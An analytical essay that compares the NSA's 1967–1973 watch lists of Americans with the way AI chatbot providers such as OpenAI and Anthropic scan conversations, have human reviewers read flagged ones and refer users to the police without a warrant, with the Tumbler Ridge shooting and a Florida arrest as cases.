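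Both totals are cumulative, and fewer Americans were on the lists at any one time. The committee's staff report puts the peak at 600 Americans in early 1973, alongside 6,000 foreign names. Allen said 800, about a third of them from the drug list. Without that third, his figure is roughly 530, close enough to 600 to suggest that the staff left out the drug names. The drug list itself peaked at 250 active American names, also in early 1973.

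In September 1973 Henry Petersen, an Assistant Attorney General, told the Attorney General that the FBI alone had "in excess of 600" individuals and organisations on the lists, which is harder to reconcile with the other counts. Either nearly all the American names still on the lists were the FBI's by then, or Petersen was counting some foreigners.

The committee's staff report puts the number of reports NSA sent out at about 2,000 from the civil disturbance list and 1,900 from the drug list. Allen testified to about 2,000 on drugs and 1,900 on everything else. Somebody probably transposed the figures, but neither account shows who. The staff report also dates its 2,000 reports inconsistently, to between 1967 and 1973 in one passage and between 1969 and 1973 in another.

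Either way, the total is about 3,900 reports, or nearly two a day over six years, and the average per name hardly changes. The 1,200 names averaged fewer than two reports each, and the 450 drug names more than four. The lower average suggests that NSA found little to report about many of the activists, although the agencies could still leave them on the list.

### How one name drew in other people

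The watch list affected more people than it named, because of what the committee called a "multiplier effect". NSA could select every intercepted message to, from or mentioning a listed person, and the messages of all the members of a listed organisation.

Suppose an agency had listed the secretary of a peace group. An analyst could have noticed a cousin in London who wrote to him about a family wedding, or two strangers, one in Boston and one in Paris, who exchanged telegrams about his last speech. No agency would have named the cousin or the strangers, or needed a reason to suspect them. Their messages might also have mentioned other people. One message that NSA intercepted this way mentioned the wife of a US senator.

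Analysts were supposed to discard anything outside the requesting agency's interest. This was a safeguard when the request was narrow, but Yarborough's request and those that followed it were broad. Senator Walter Mondale gave an example at the hearing without identifying anyone. A leading antiwar activist, whom Mondale knew to be a moderate, had sent a message to a popular singer abroad. The activist was organising a peace concert and hoped the singer would perform or contribute money.

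Allen did not say that the analyst had made a mistake in passing this on. He explained that the Defense Intelligence Agency had asked about the funding of American peace and antiwar groups, and this peace activist was asking for support from overseas. The analyst had therefore applied the test correctly. According to Mondale, the activist later left the antiwar movement because he objected so strongly to its militancy and violent rhetoric.

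### Whose names they were

The committee did not publish the names. It said the people listed ranged from members of radical groups and celebrities to ordinary citizens who had protested against their government, and that the organisations ranged from communist fronts to peaceful groups.

In 2013 a government panel that hears appeals over secret documents released seven names from NSA's internal history. The National Security Archive (2013), which had brought the appeal, published them:

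- Martin Luther King
- Whitney Young, head of the Urban League, a civil rights organisation
- Muhammad Ali, the boxer
- Tom Wicker, a *New York Times* journalist
- Art Buchwald, a humorous columnist at the *Washington Post*
- Senator Frank Church
- Senator Howard Baker

Both senators later sat on the Church Committee.

Nobody has published the agencies' reasons for choosing these people, so the Archive's editors, Matthew Aid and William Burr, could only guess. Most of the seven had criticised the Vietnam War. King was speaking against it by 1967, and the FBI had been wiretapping him for years. Ali refused to be drafted. Young was on good terms with President Johnson and turned publicly against the war only in 1969. Buchwald had read a report that killing one enemy soldier cost $332,000. He proposed offering defectors a $25,000 house, a colour television and a country club membership instead.

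Baker did not fit, because he supported the war and had complained that Johnson was not bombing enough of the important targets. The editors called his inclusion "the real mystery".

In 2017 the Archive published further documents and reported that NSA's history had confused the watch list with the agency's separate files on Americans. History News Network relayed the correction in *National Security Agency's own history of tracking of U.S. Citizens is flawed*. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr, 2017) lists Wicker and Buchwald among the people in those files, along with the actors Gregory Peck and Joanne Woodward. A mention in an intercepted message could be enough to open a file, so NSA may have had one on Buchwald even if no agency ever asked it to look for him. The same could be true of Baker.

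The other four names come from the same unreliable history. King's is the easiest to believe, since writers in the 1970s had identified him as an NSA target and the FBI, the main supplier of names, was already pursuing him. Whether Young, Ali and Church were on the list seems to be an open question. Popular accounts still say all seven were on it, though the evidence does not support that claim for all of them.

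Burr says the watch list also included Ralph Abernathy, a civil rights leader and close colleague of King's; the actor Donald Sutherland; Vietnam Veterans Against the War; and Women's Liberation. Women's Liberation was a broad movement, and if NSA used its name as a search term, it is hard to say whose messages the agency would have thought irrelevant. The FBI was investigating the movement on the theory that women's activities in it might lead to demonstrations and violence.

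### The standard that the government had given up

Book II contrasts theories of this kind with a standard from 1924. Four years earlier, the Justice Department had arrested thousands of suspected radicals in the Palmer raids. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone responded to these and other abuses by barring the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, from concerning itself with people's opinions and limiting its investigations to "such conduct as is forbidden by the laws of the United States".

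The committee called this standard clear and workable. An agent could apply it by asking which law the person seemed to have broken, and a superior could check the answer. It would have kept a great many of the 1,200 names away from NSA, though it would not have stopped every abuse, because an agent can suspect somebody of a crime on poor evidence.

Stone's rule lasted little more than a decade. In the mid-1930s President Franklin Roosevelt told the FBI to investigate "subversive activities". None of the presidents from Roosevelt to Kennedy who used the word "subversive" in such orders defined it. The FBI sorted people under labels such as "agitators" and "key activists". In August 1967, two months before Yarborough's cable, it began an index of "rabble rousers" after a member of a commission on the riots asked the bureau how many militants there were. It eventually defined a rabble rouser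 as "a demagogue", a person who tried to arouse others to violence by appealing to their emotions and prejudices.

These labels mattered to NSA because the agencies drew on their existing investigations when they sent it names. According to Book II, the watch list included people and groups the FBI had selected for domestic intelligence work, and others the CIA had selected for CHAOS, its programme on the foreign links of American dissent. NSA thus adopted the other agencies' criteria when it accepted the names, probably without knowing what the criteria were.

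Much of the harm came from the idea of a "potential" for violence. This standard allowed the FBI to go from investigating people who had committed violence to investigating people who might, and then people who knew them or agreed with them. A White House official who coordinated proposals for wider surveillance in 1970 later said such investigations could move from bombers to picketers and finally to "the kid with the bumper sticker of the opposing candidate".

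The search for foreign influence had a different defect, the lack of a natural end. The CIA reasoned that it could not judge foreign involvement in a group without knowing "whether each and every one of these persons has any connection to foreigners". It reported in 1967, 1968 and 1971 that foreigners were not directing the protests. Presidents Johnson and Nixon did not believe this and asked the agency to look harder, so it expanded its coverage to test its negative finding.

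NSA's searches could not settle the matter either. Allen said they had shown foreign influence and support, but he admitted that NSA's perspective was "clearly biased" because it saw only messages that involved a foreign contact. His understanding was that the other agencies had concluded there was very little foreign control.

The committee accepted that the Soviet Union was running intelligence operations in the United States, that racist groups were using force, and that some dissidents were violent. A government has to look into such dangers. But the committee objected that nobody had worked out how to separate the people involved from everyone else who belonged to the same movements.

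### The rules that NSA did not follow

NSA already had at least one precise rule, the directive that excluded messages between Americans. An analyst could apply it just by identifying the sender and the recipient, without deciding what counted as subversion, but NSA did not apply it to the watch list.

NSA estimated that one in ten of its 2,000 civil disturbance reports, or about 200, came from messages between two Americans. Allen argued that the directive dealt with security regulations and did not define NSA's mission. But his deputy, Benson Buffham, told the committee he thought intercepting and distributing such messages fell outside that mission. NSA also hid the reports based on these messages more carefully than the rest until 1969, when it extended the same secrecy to the whole programme. The officials who did this probably thought the exclusion was relevant.

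The US Intelligence Board was another possible check. Each year from 1966 it gave NSA a list of subjects the government wanted foreign intelligence on, and its members could then send NSA more detailed requests within those subjects. In his opening statement, Allen said the board had validated the requirements behind the watch list. He gave two examples, the protection of the President, which the board added in 1970, and drugs, which it added in August 1971. By then NSA had been intercepting messages about drugs for more than a year.

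Allen gave no such example for civil disturbances. The staff found that the board had never validated a requirement on that subject or discussed the listing of Americans. When Hart pressed him, Allen agreed that there was no record that the board had considered it. He could only presume that the members knew, since their own agencies were sending the names.

Other NSA officials went further and told the committee that when an agency on the board, such as the FBI, submitted a name, the submission itself counted as that agency's approval. The staff report suggests a simpler explanation, that nobody asked the board for a decision because formal approval would have let more people know about the programme.

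Even the requirement of a foreign connection weakened over time. Yarborough's request, which began the programme, had asked about foreign control or influence. The MINARET charter of July 1969 also covered information on Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", whether or not any foreigner was involved. The charter regulated how NSA handled the material and set no test for choosing names, but it is the closest thing to a written description of whom the programme covered.

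### Allen's defence

Allen denied that NSA had accepted whatever it was given. He testified that the agency's director and deputy director approved the subject categories, and that managers below them kept the work under review. From 1969, agencies had to submit names in writing through official channels. At NSA's request, they also reviewed their lists periodically to remove names that were inappropriate or no longer necessary. Two Attorneys General, John Mitchell and Richard Kleindienst, and a Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had also reviewed the activity.

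The figures give him some support on the removal of names. If agencies submitted about 1,200 names over six years and no more than 600 were on the list at its height, many must have been removed. The narcotics bureau, which had promised to update its list every month, also had far fewer active names at its peak than it submitted in total. The figures do not show why names were removed, however, and an agency may have dropped people only because they had stopped travelling or organising.

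Allen knew of at least two cases in which an agency proposed adding substantially more names and NSA told it not to send them. One of these agencies was the Department of Justice. There was no formal record of that refusal because the discussions ended before the request reached the Attorney General.

These refusals are the best evidence that NSA exercised some judgment, but it refused the names for an odd reason, which was that they looked too much like law enforcement. A foreign intelligence agency has good reason to stay out of police work, and the committee probably would not have wanted NSA to do more of it. Still, the effect was nearly the reverse of Stone's rule, because NSA was more willing to accept people suspected of foreign sympathies than people suspected of crimes, except in drug cases.

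The outside reviews appear to have been limited. When Senator Richard Schweiker asked who had "approved" the activity, Allen replied that his own word had been "reviewed". He knew of no written approval by any Attorney General. Mitchell and Laird had seen a January 1971 memorandum from Admiral Noel Gayler, then NSA's director, on the agency's contribution to domestic intelligence. It covered drugs and foreign support for subversive activities but did not specifically mention watch lists. The staff concluded that these officials were generally aware that NSA was monitoring Americans and did nothing to stop it.

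There is also some doubt about the internal reviews. Gayler testified that he learned of the watch list only about a year after he became director in 1969, but one of his subordinates testified that Gayler had reviewed every piece of MINARET material. Allen, who had looked into the conflicting accounts, thought that memories had failed. If Gayler did review the material and later forgot, his review was probably not thorough.

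Nobody at NSA claimed that the director or his deputy had examined each name. Schweiker asked Allen whether NSA had any criteria for accepting the names it received. Allen said that NSA had refused some names, but had generally accepted them when senior officials at the other agencies assured it that this was appropriate. This practice was one of the first things Allen changed. In September 1973, he asked the agencies to certify their lists again.

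Mondale put it to Allen that an agency would say a name concerned drugs, the President's safety, or foreign influence on the antiwar movement, but NSA could not really know the reason for the request or how the agency was using the results. Allen replied, "In a strict sense that is certainly correct."

### What the record supports

NSA did apply some standards to the watch list. It approved subjects, demanded written requests after 1969, refused some names and had the agencies review the rest. The committee criticized the standards as imprecise but did not claim that there were none. In Book II, it found that "the absence of precise standards for intelligence investigations of Americans contributed to overbreadth". It also found that the agencies had used "imprecise and overinclusive criteria".

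Allen's evidence does not rebut that finding, because almost everything he described was a check on the request rather than the person. An official could confirm that a name had arrived in writing, from the proper office, under an approved subject. The name of a man who had organised a concert could pass all these checks. No one outside the requesting agency had to be satisfied that the American had done, or was likely to do, something that justified reading his messages.

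NSA had versions of forms, reviewers and regular audits, so it would not be enough to find these in a modern system. It is more useful to ask what facts about a person, or about something he has written, the reviewers need before they may act.

Precision would not have been enough, though. The rule against using messages between two Americans was precise, and NSA set it aside for six years without telling the people it protected. Because the directive was secret, they could not have known that they had lost its protection. If a provider publishes an exact test for disclosing a conversation, its users can at least complain when they learn that it has broken the test. But a user whose chat log is given to an agency without notice may be no better able to find out than the activist who wrote to the singer.

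## How AI providers pick out conversations for review

Chatbot users come to a reviewer's attention because of something they typed, whereas people were on the NSA's watch list because of what an official at some agency believed about them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the largest review system for which there is a detailed account. Software scans conversations and flags some for trained reviewers, who read them and then dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a closer look.

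### The software

OpenAI's software examines how users behave as well as what they write. The company names four main tools without explaining them, but all four are common in the industry:

- A classifier is a program that developers have trained on labelled examples. It gives a message or an image a score for how likely it is to belong to a category, such as threats. The company decides how high the score must be to raise a flag.
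- A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in steps before it answers. It can compare a whole conversation with a written policy.
- Hash matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal files. It finds copies of material that somebody has already identified.
- A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as words or web addresses.

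The blocklist is the closest to the NSA's method, since the computer only has to find a match. But a sentence like "he won't be laughing on Friday" contains no word worth putting on a list. A classifier or a reasoning model might still flag it as a threat if the rest of the conversation pointed that way.

OpenAI scans text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). To find child sexual abuse images, the company has used a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection charity, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats such material online.

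OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safety features worked less reliably in long conversations, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. By April 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had become better at recognising warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several.

OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Opting out of training does not exempt users from the scanning, as BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* pointed out.

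### The reviewers

When the software flags a conversation or an account, a reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without fully determining what the user meant. The reviewers work in secure systems, with limited access to user data and a duty of confidentiality.

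If the reviewer sees little risk and no violation, the case ends there or drops down the queue. If the user has broken a rule that carries a ban, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal, but OpenAI says only that it "may" notify them of its reasons. If a reviewer reads a conversation and dismisses it, the user presumably never finds out.

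Investigators look more thoroughly at cases that suggest serious real-world harm. They assess the risk using "structured criteria", which the April post does not set out, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. A case may then go to the police if it meets a separate test.

On paper, OpenAI's review is a better check than any the NSA had. Its reviewers have to look at evidence about the person, because the user's own words triggered the review.

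How well reviewers do their job depends on how much time they have. In August 2025 OpenAI called its reviewers "a small team", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living.

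Cox (2026) used leaked documents to report, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. This work is separate from safety review, but it means a stranger may see a chat that no software flagged as dangerous.

OpenAI is also letting the software do more without waiting for a reviewer. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT could automatically end a chat if the user seemed to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). In November it added warnings and 24-hour suspensions for users who ask for material that sexualises children. A lost chat or a day's suspension is a small penalty, and it may spare the user human review of the conversation. But the October announcement did not define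 the warning signs of violence that the software looks for (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

### Anthropic and Google

The arrest report in the Florida case suggests that Anthropic works in the same order. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two conversations that Anthropic reported to the police within six weeks, and found no published threshold for either report. Two reported conversations cannot show how many conversations Anthropic's reviewers read, or what usually happens to the ones they read.

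There is even less evidence about Google. BGR listed Google's Gemini, along with Claude and ChatGPT, as a chatbot that lets users keep their chats out of training, but warned that companies like OpenAI still monitor chats for safety. It is reasonable to expect Google to scan for some of the same things as OpenAI, but its reviewers may not see the same context or follow the same steps.

### Starting from the message instead of the name

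Where NSA began with a name, a provider reaches one only at the end, when somebody looks up the account behind a flagged message.

A chatbot's safety software checks every user, so it can single out anyone, including people no official has heard of. The NSA watch list, by contrast, mainly endangered the few hundred Americans on it at any one time and the people who wrote to or about them.

This is fairer than the watch list in one respect, because the software doesn't need information about a user's friends, the organisation he belongs to or the FBI's opinion of him. If the activist who wrote to a singer about a peace concert had asked a chatbot to help draft the invitation, software that screens for threats of violence should not have flagged it.

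That protection depends on what the software is set to detect, so selecting by content can be narrower than the watch list or far broader. If it were set to find attempts to raise money abroad for political causes, it would flag the activist's draft, along with similar drafts by thousands of people no agency would have thought to name.

A user's identity becomes relevant again once the software has flagged him. The reviewer may look at his past behaviour, and to enforce a ban OpenAI must recognise him if he returns, so it must keep some record of the people it has banned. That record is a list of people to look out for, although each was added because of a decision about something that happened on the service, and can appeal.

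### What the published figures cover

OpenAI publishes more about the cases it reports than about the flags that led to them. According to its *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI made 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-exploitation reports, in the first half of 2026. Neither number is a count of people. OpenAI explained in its child-safety report for the first half of 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports.

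For violence, the main figure is OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Bot Mutiny added that the announcement did not count banned accounts, paused accounts or ended chats. Neither of OpenAI's two descriptions of its review process gives an error rate.

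OpenAI plans to publish the first of its half-yearly Community Safety Reports in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" and an account of how well its safeguards work, but Rijo noted that it had not committed to any particular measurements.

One accuracy result is public, but it concerns images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that helps human reviewers by scoring unfamiliar images for signs of child sexual abuse. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), it flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early tests with partner companies while catching the same number of abusive ones, so its flags were about twice as likely to be right.

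The second of these results follows from the first. If an older tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10 to about 19 per cent. If 400 of the original 1,000 had been abusive, the share would rise from 40 to about 77 per cent. The published figures fit either case, and do not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

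Threats are probably harder to judge than abusive images, because the same violent sentence could come from a stalker or a screenwriter, while an abusive image is illegal whatever the user intended.

Outside testing provides some evidence of missed cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reported on tests with more than a dozen teenagers' accounts linked to parents' accounts. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but no alert reached the parents. According to OpenAI's April post, such alerts depend on both software and human reviewers, so either could have been at fault. The tests involved danger to the user rather than to others, so they are only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI detects threats.

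### An illustrative calculation

Very few people are planning violence at any time, so even accurate software will raise mostly false alarms. Statisticians call the share of people with a given trait the base rate. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real provider.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning violence. The software flags 90 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 planners and about one million other people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning violence.

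Reviewers then examine all the flags. Suppose they forward 90 per cent of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the other people flagged. That leaves 810 planners and about 10,000 other people. The reviewers have rejected 99 per cent of the false flags, but more than nine in ten of the remaining cases are still false. The software has missed 100 planners and the reviewers another 90, for a total of 190.

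The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Users flagged | Planners left after review | Others left after review | Planners as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | About 1 million | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |
| The software catches 99% of planners | About 1 million | 891 | About 10,000 | 8.2% |
| The software wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest | About 101,000 | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

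Catching more of the planners barely changes the mix of flagged users, because there are so few planners. Reducing false flags to a tenth changes it greatly and also saves reviewers from reading about 900,000 innocent people's conversations. Reviewers could reach the same final share of 45 per cent by letting through only 0.1 per cent of the false flags, but they would still have to read a million users' chats. At five minutes each, that would take over 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working full time for a year.

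The calculation favours the software in one way, because it counts each user only once, while users have many conversations and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of conversations, and its mistakes were independent, a person with 100 conversations would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the software would probably wrongly flag certain people repeatedly, such as crime novelists.

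OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than the 10,810 cases left in the example. Part of the reason may be the further investigation, which the example leaves out. OpenAI may also set a higher bar for flags, or real planners may be rarer than the example assumes. A higher bar would spare many innocent users but usually miss more of the dangerous ones, and the number of referrals alone is not enough to tell how OpenAI has balanced the two.

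### Whether the scanning is justified

The best argument for scanning is that it can find a dangerous person whom nobody else could notice. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting in Palm Beach, describes a former Goldman Sachs analyst who wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. He planned to wait in her gym's car park with flowers and shoot her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. In some chats he said that she did not know about the threats.

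Software flagged a man's chats, reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported them to the FBI. Detectives compared the logs with text messages he had sent to a woman who had been trying to block him. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, with a ban on contacting her or possessing guns. An agency working from a list of names would probably have had no reason to include him.

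Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but the texts gave the detectives evidence from outside the chatbot. Such cases are hard to rely on because mistaken flags, unlike arrests, usually do not make the news. Readers also cannot tell from one success how many other people's conversations reviewers had to read to find it.

Those other conversations may look much the same to a machine. A novelist may describe a murder in detail, and a man who has just lost his job may write that he wants to kill his boss. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted by Al-Sibai, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes for work.

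OpenAI says its reviewers consider the context. A few surrounding messages will often make it obvious that a murder is part of a novel. Context helps less with an angry user, who may not explain himself. The reviewer can read his earlier chats but, unlike a friend or a doctor, cannot look at him and ask whether he means it.

Reading a conversation for context also intrudes on privacy. To establish that a lawyer's chat is harmless, a reviewer may have to read a client's confidential account of the crime. The lawyer will not get into trouble, but a stranger will have learned the client's secret. NSA's analysts likewise had to read messages before discarding them. One confidential reading by a trained reviewer is a small harm compared with a murder, as supporters of scanning could argue, but a great many people may suffer that harm for each murder prevented.

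Some false alarms could be deliberate. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would deal with "swatters", who might pose as someone else and type threats to send armed police to that person's home. A reviewer who sees behaviour over time has some defence against this, because a new account containing only a threat and a full name ought to look suspicious, though a patient impostor could build up a more convincing history.

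Scanning may also change what people write. Huxiu suggested that users who fear monitoring might censor themselves, including those who most need to talk to somebody. The more careful plotters would presumably stop confiding in the chatbot too. The software would then find fewer real plots, while novelists and angry employees unaware of the scanning would keep triggering it.

Other critics expected the scanning to spread to new subjects. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, but Al-Sibai cited the technology industry's record of expanding surveillance under public, corporate and government pressure. OpenAI has since added alerts for parents and begun ending some chats automatically, which gives it more ways to step in without calling the police. The test of the parental alerts suggests that OpenAI catches too little in some areas. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at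 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, thought heavier monitoring was the predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users had done.

Providers will probably continue to face pressure to review conversations on more subjects, and they can respond to it more easily than NSA could. After the Army asked NSA in October 1967 about foreign influence on protest groups, government agencies still had to send NSA the names of people to search for. A provider can add a category to its policy and have software apply it to every user.

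## When AI providers tell the police without a warrant

If an AI provider's reviewers conclude that a user may hurt somebody, the company can tell the police without a warrant. American law permits this in an emergency, but it lets the company decide whether there is one and does not require it to tell anyone. Whether the police are told therefore depends largely on the provider's own test for calling them, which OpenAI loosened between June 2025 and February 2026.

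### What the emergency rule permits

The rule is an exception to the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from revealing what is in them. The current text of the rule, section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the United States Code, is available on FindLaw, a legal reference site. It allows a provider to give messages to a "governmental entity" if the provider believes "in good faith" that somebody is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the emergency is too urgent for disclosure to wait. The 2010 edition of the code from GPO, the federal government's printer, has the same wording, so the rule is older than any of the chatbots.

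The exception covers only "communications relating to the emergency". If a man writes that he is going to shoot his brother, the provider can hand over that conversation and probably earlier ones about the brother, but not questions about his tax return. A parallel exception covers account data, which the police would need to find him.

Good faith means that the provider honestly believes there is an emergency, even if it is wrong. The version of the law that Congress passed in 2001 required the provider to believe "reasonably" in an "immediate" danger, but Congress removed both words in 2002. A user who sued over a mistaken report would therefore probably have to show that the company did not really believe there was a danger, which is much harder than showing that it judged badly. A court might still treat a belief with no basis as dishonest.

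Under the exception, a provider "may" disclose a conversation but has no duty to, so a provider that does not report one does not violate section 2702, however alarming the conversation was.

Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people, so whether it covers a conversation with a machine is open to argument. If it does not, a provider needs no exception to disclose a chat, and its own privacy policy becomes the main limit. The Act also defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. Read literally, the emergency exception does not cover a disclosure to the Canadian police.

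### Requests by the police and referrals by the provider

Either the police or the provider can initiate an emergency disclosure. Police searching for a kidnapped child may ask a provider for a suspect's recent chats. A provider may also notice a threat and contact the police itself, which is called a referral.

OpenAI's policy on government data requests (OpenAI, 2026), which took effect on 1 January, requires an officer making an emergency request to describe the emergency and explain why there is no time to obtain a warrant or other legal process. The officer must also specify the records and the period, and explain how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI then decides case by case. It has to take many of the answers on trust, but it at least asks why an agency wants a particular person's messages, which NSA seldom did.

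That policy covers only OpenAI's responses to governments, so it does not apply to referrals. OpenAI has not published a matching list of what its own staff must establish before they call the police.

An OpenAI reviewer who refers a user to the police has read what the user wrote but knows almost nothing else about him, whereas a detective who asks for someone's chats usually knows something about him already, such as that his wife is missing or that he recently bought a gun.

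In the same policy, OpenAI promises to tell users about a government demand for their data before handing anything over, unless the law forbids notice. It also makes exceptions for exceptional cases, such as emergencies in which a warning could endanger someone. The promise does not cover reports that OpenAI itself decides to make to the police. If OpenAI reports someone by mistake and the police decide not to visit, that person may never learn that the police have their name.

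### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's test for referring users to the police became a public issue because of an account it had decided not to report. In June 2025, its software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. Mother Jones (2026) reported that a group of employees debated calling the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

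On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people: two relatives at home, and five children and a staff member at a secondary school. Van Rootselaar also gravely wounded another child before dying by suicide.

O'Leary wrote that, from what OpenAI could see in June 2025, it had not found "credible and imminent planning". This is a demanding standard, because a user might write about killing people for weeks without mentioning a place or a date, and could be dangerous without having planned anything. Outsiders can't easily judge how close this account came to meeting it. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

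The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave that account to the police. OpenAI had been worried enough to close the first account in June, but it told no one and may have lost its best way to monitor the person using it.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026). The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is Canada's federal police force and also does the local policing in much of the province. But Mother Jones noted that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to do more, or they might equally have added it to their file without preventing the shooting. The evidence probably doesn't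 support a stronger claim than that a report could have prevented it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

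So OpenAI had apparently relaxed its test before the shooting, while the banned account was still on record. The exact date of the change would show how much time the company had to review its old cases. Global News asked OpenAI when it made the changes and received no answer.

O'Leary also promised:

- a direct point of contact for the Canadian police
- further work on the referral criteria with the government and experts
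- better detection of banned users who return
- periodic reviews of how readily the software flags possible violence
- help for distressed users that suits their own country and community.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, wanted more detail. After speaking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Solomon announced that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and report to the RCMP any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

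In early September, a Vancouver law firm announced another 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman on behalf of witnesses to the shooting, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and called this inexcusable and disgraceful in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

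### The arrest in Florida

The Florida woman who wrote to Claude was criminally charged four days after the first message. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the sequence from the arrest report and court records. On 26 September 2026 the woman allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun, and according to Tech Times UK she also described the situation as a "last chance".

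Investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that her messages were severe enough to go to human reviewers, who reported them. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November.

If the arrest report is right, this referral might have met even a strict test. The messages identified a target and a weapon, and the words "last chance" suggested that she might act soon. A person can write all of that in a diary without meaning to do it, but a reviewer at Anthropic had no way to find out whether she meant it.

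The charge also depends on whether another person could have viewed the threat. Florida's section 836.10 makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as quoted by McArthur (2022), a reporter for the local station WINK News. Somebody who types a threat to a chatbot may think that nobody else will see it, but the prosecution could argue that Anthropic's reviewers were able to read it. On that argument, the company's monitoring would supply one of the elements of the crime, and the same threat would be lawful in a paper diary but illegal if typed to Claude. Her lawyer could reply that she did not send the message to anybody.

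The arrest does not seem to have changed Anthropic's rules. The privacy policy that allowed the company to share the messages had been in force since 10 September, before the woman wrote them. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told users that they are "never truly anonymous".

### The published tests, word by word

The table compares the wording of the emergency exception with the tests OpenAI and Anthropic have published. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) is the source for OpenAI's test at the time of the Tumbler Ridge controversy.

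| Text | Danger that justifies disclosure |
|---|---|
| Section 2702(b)(8) | "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" |
| OpenAI on referrals, August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI on referrals, early 2026, as quoted by Geist | "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" |
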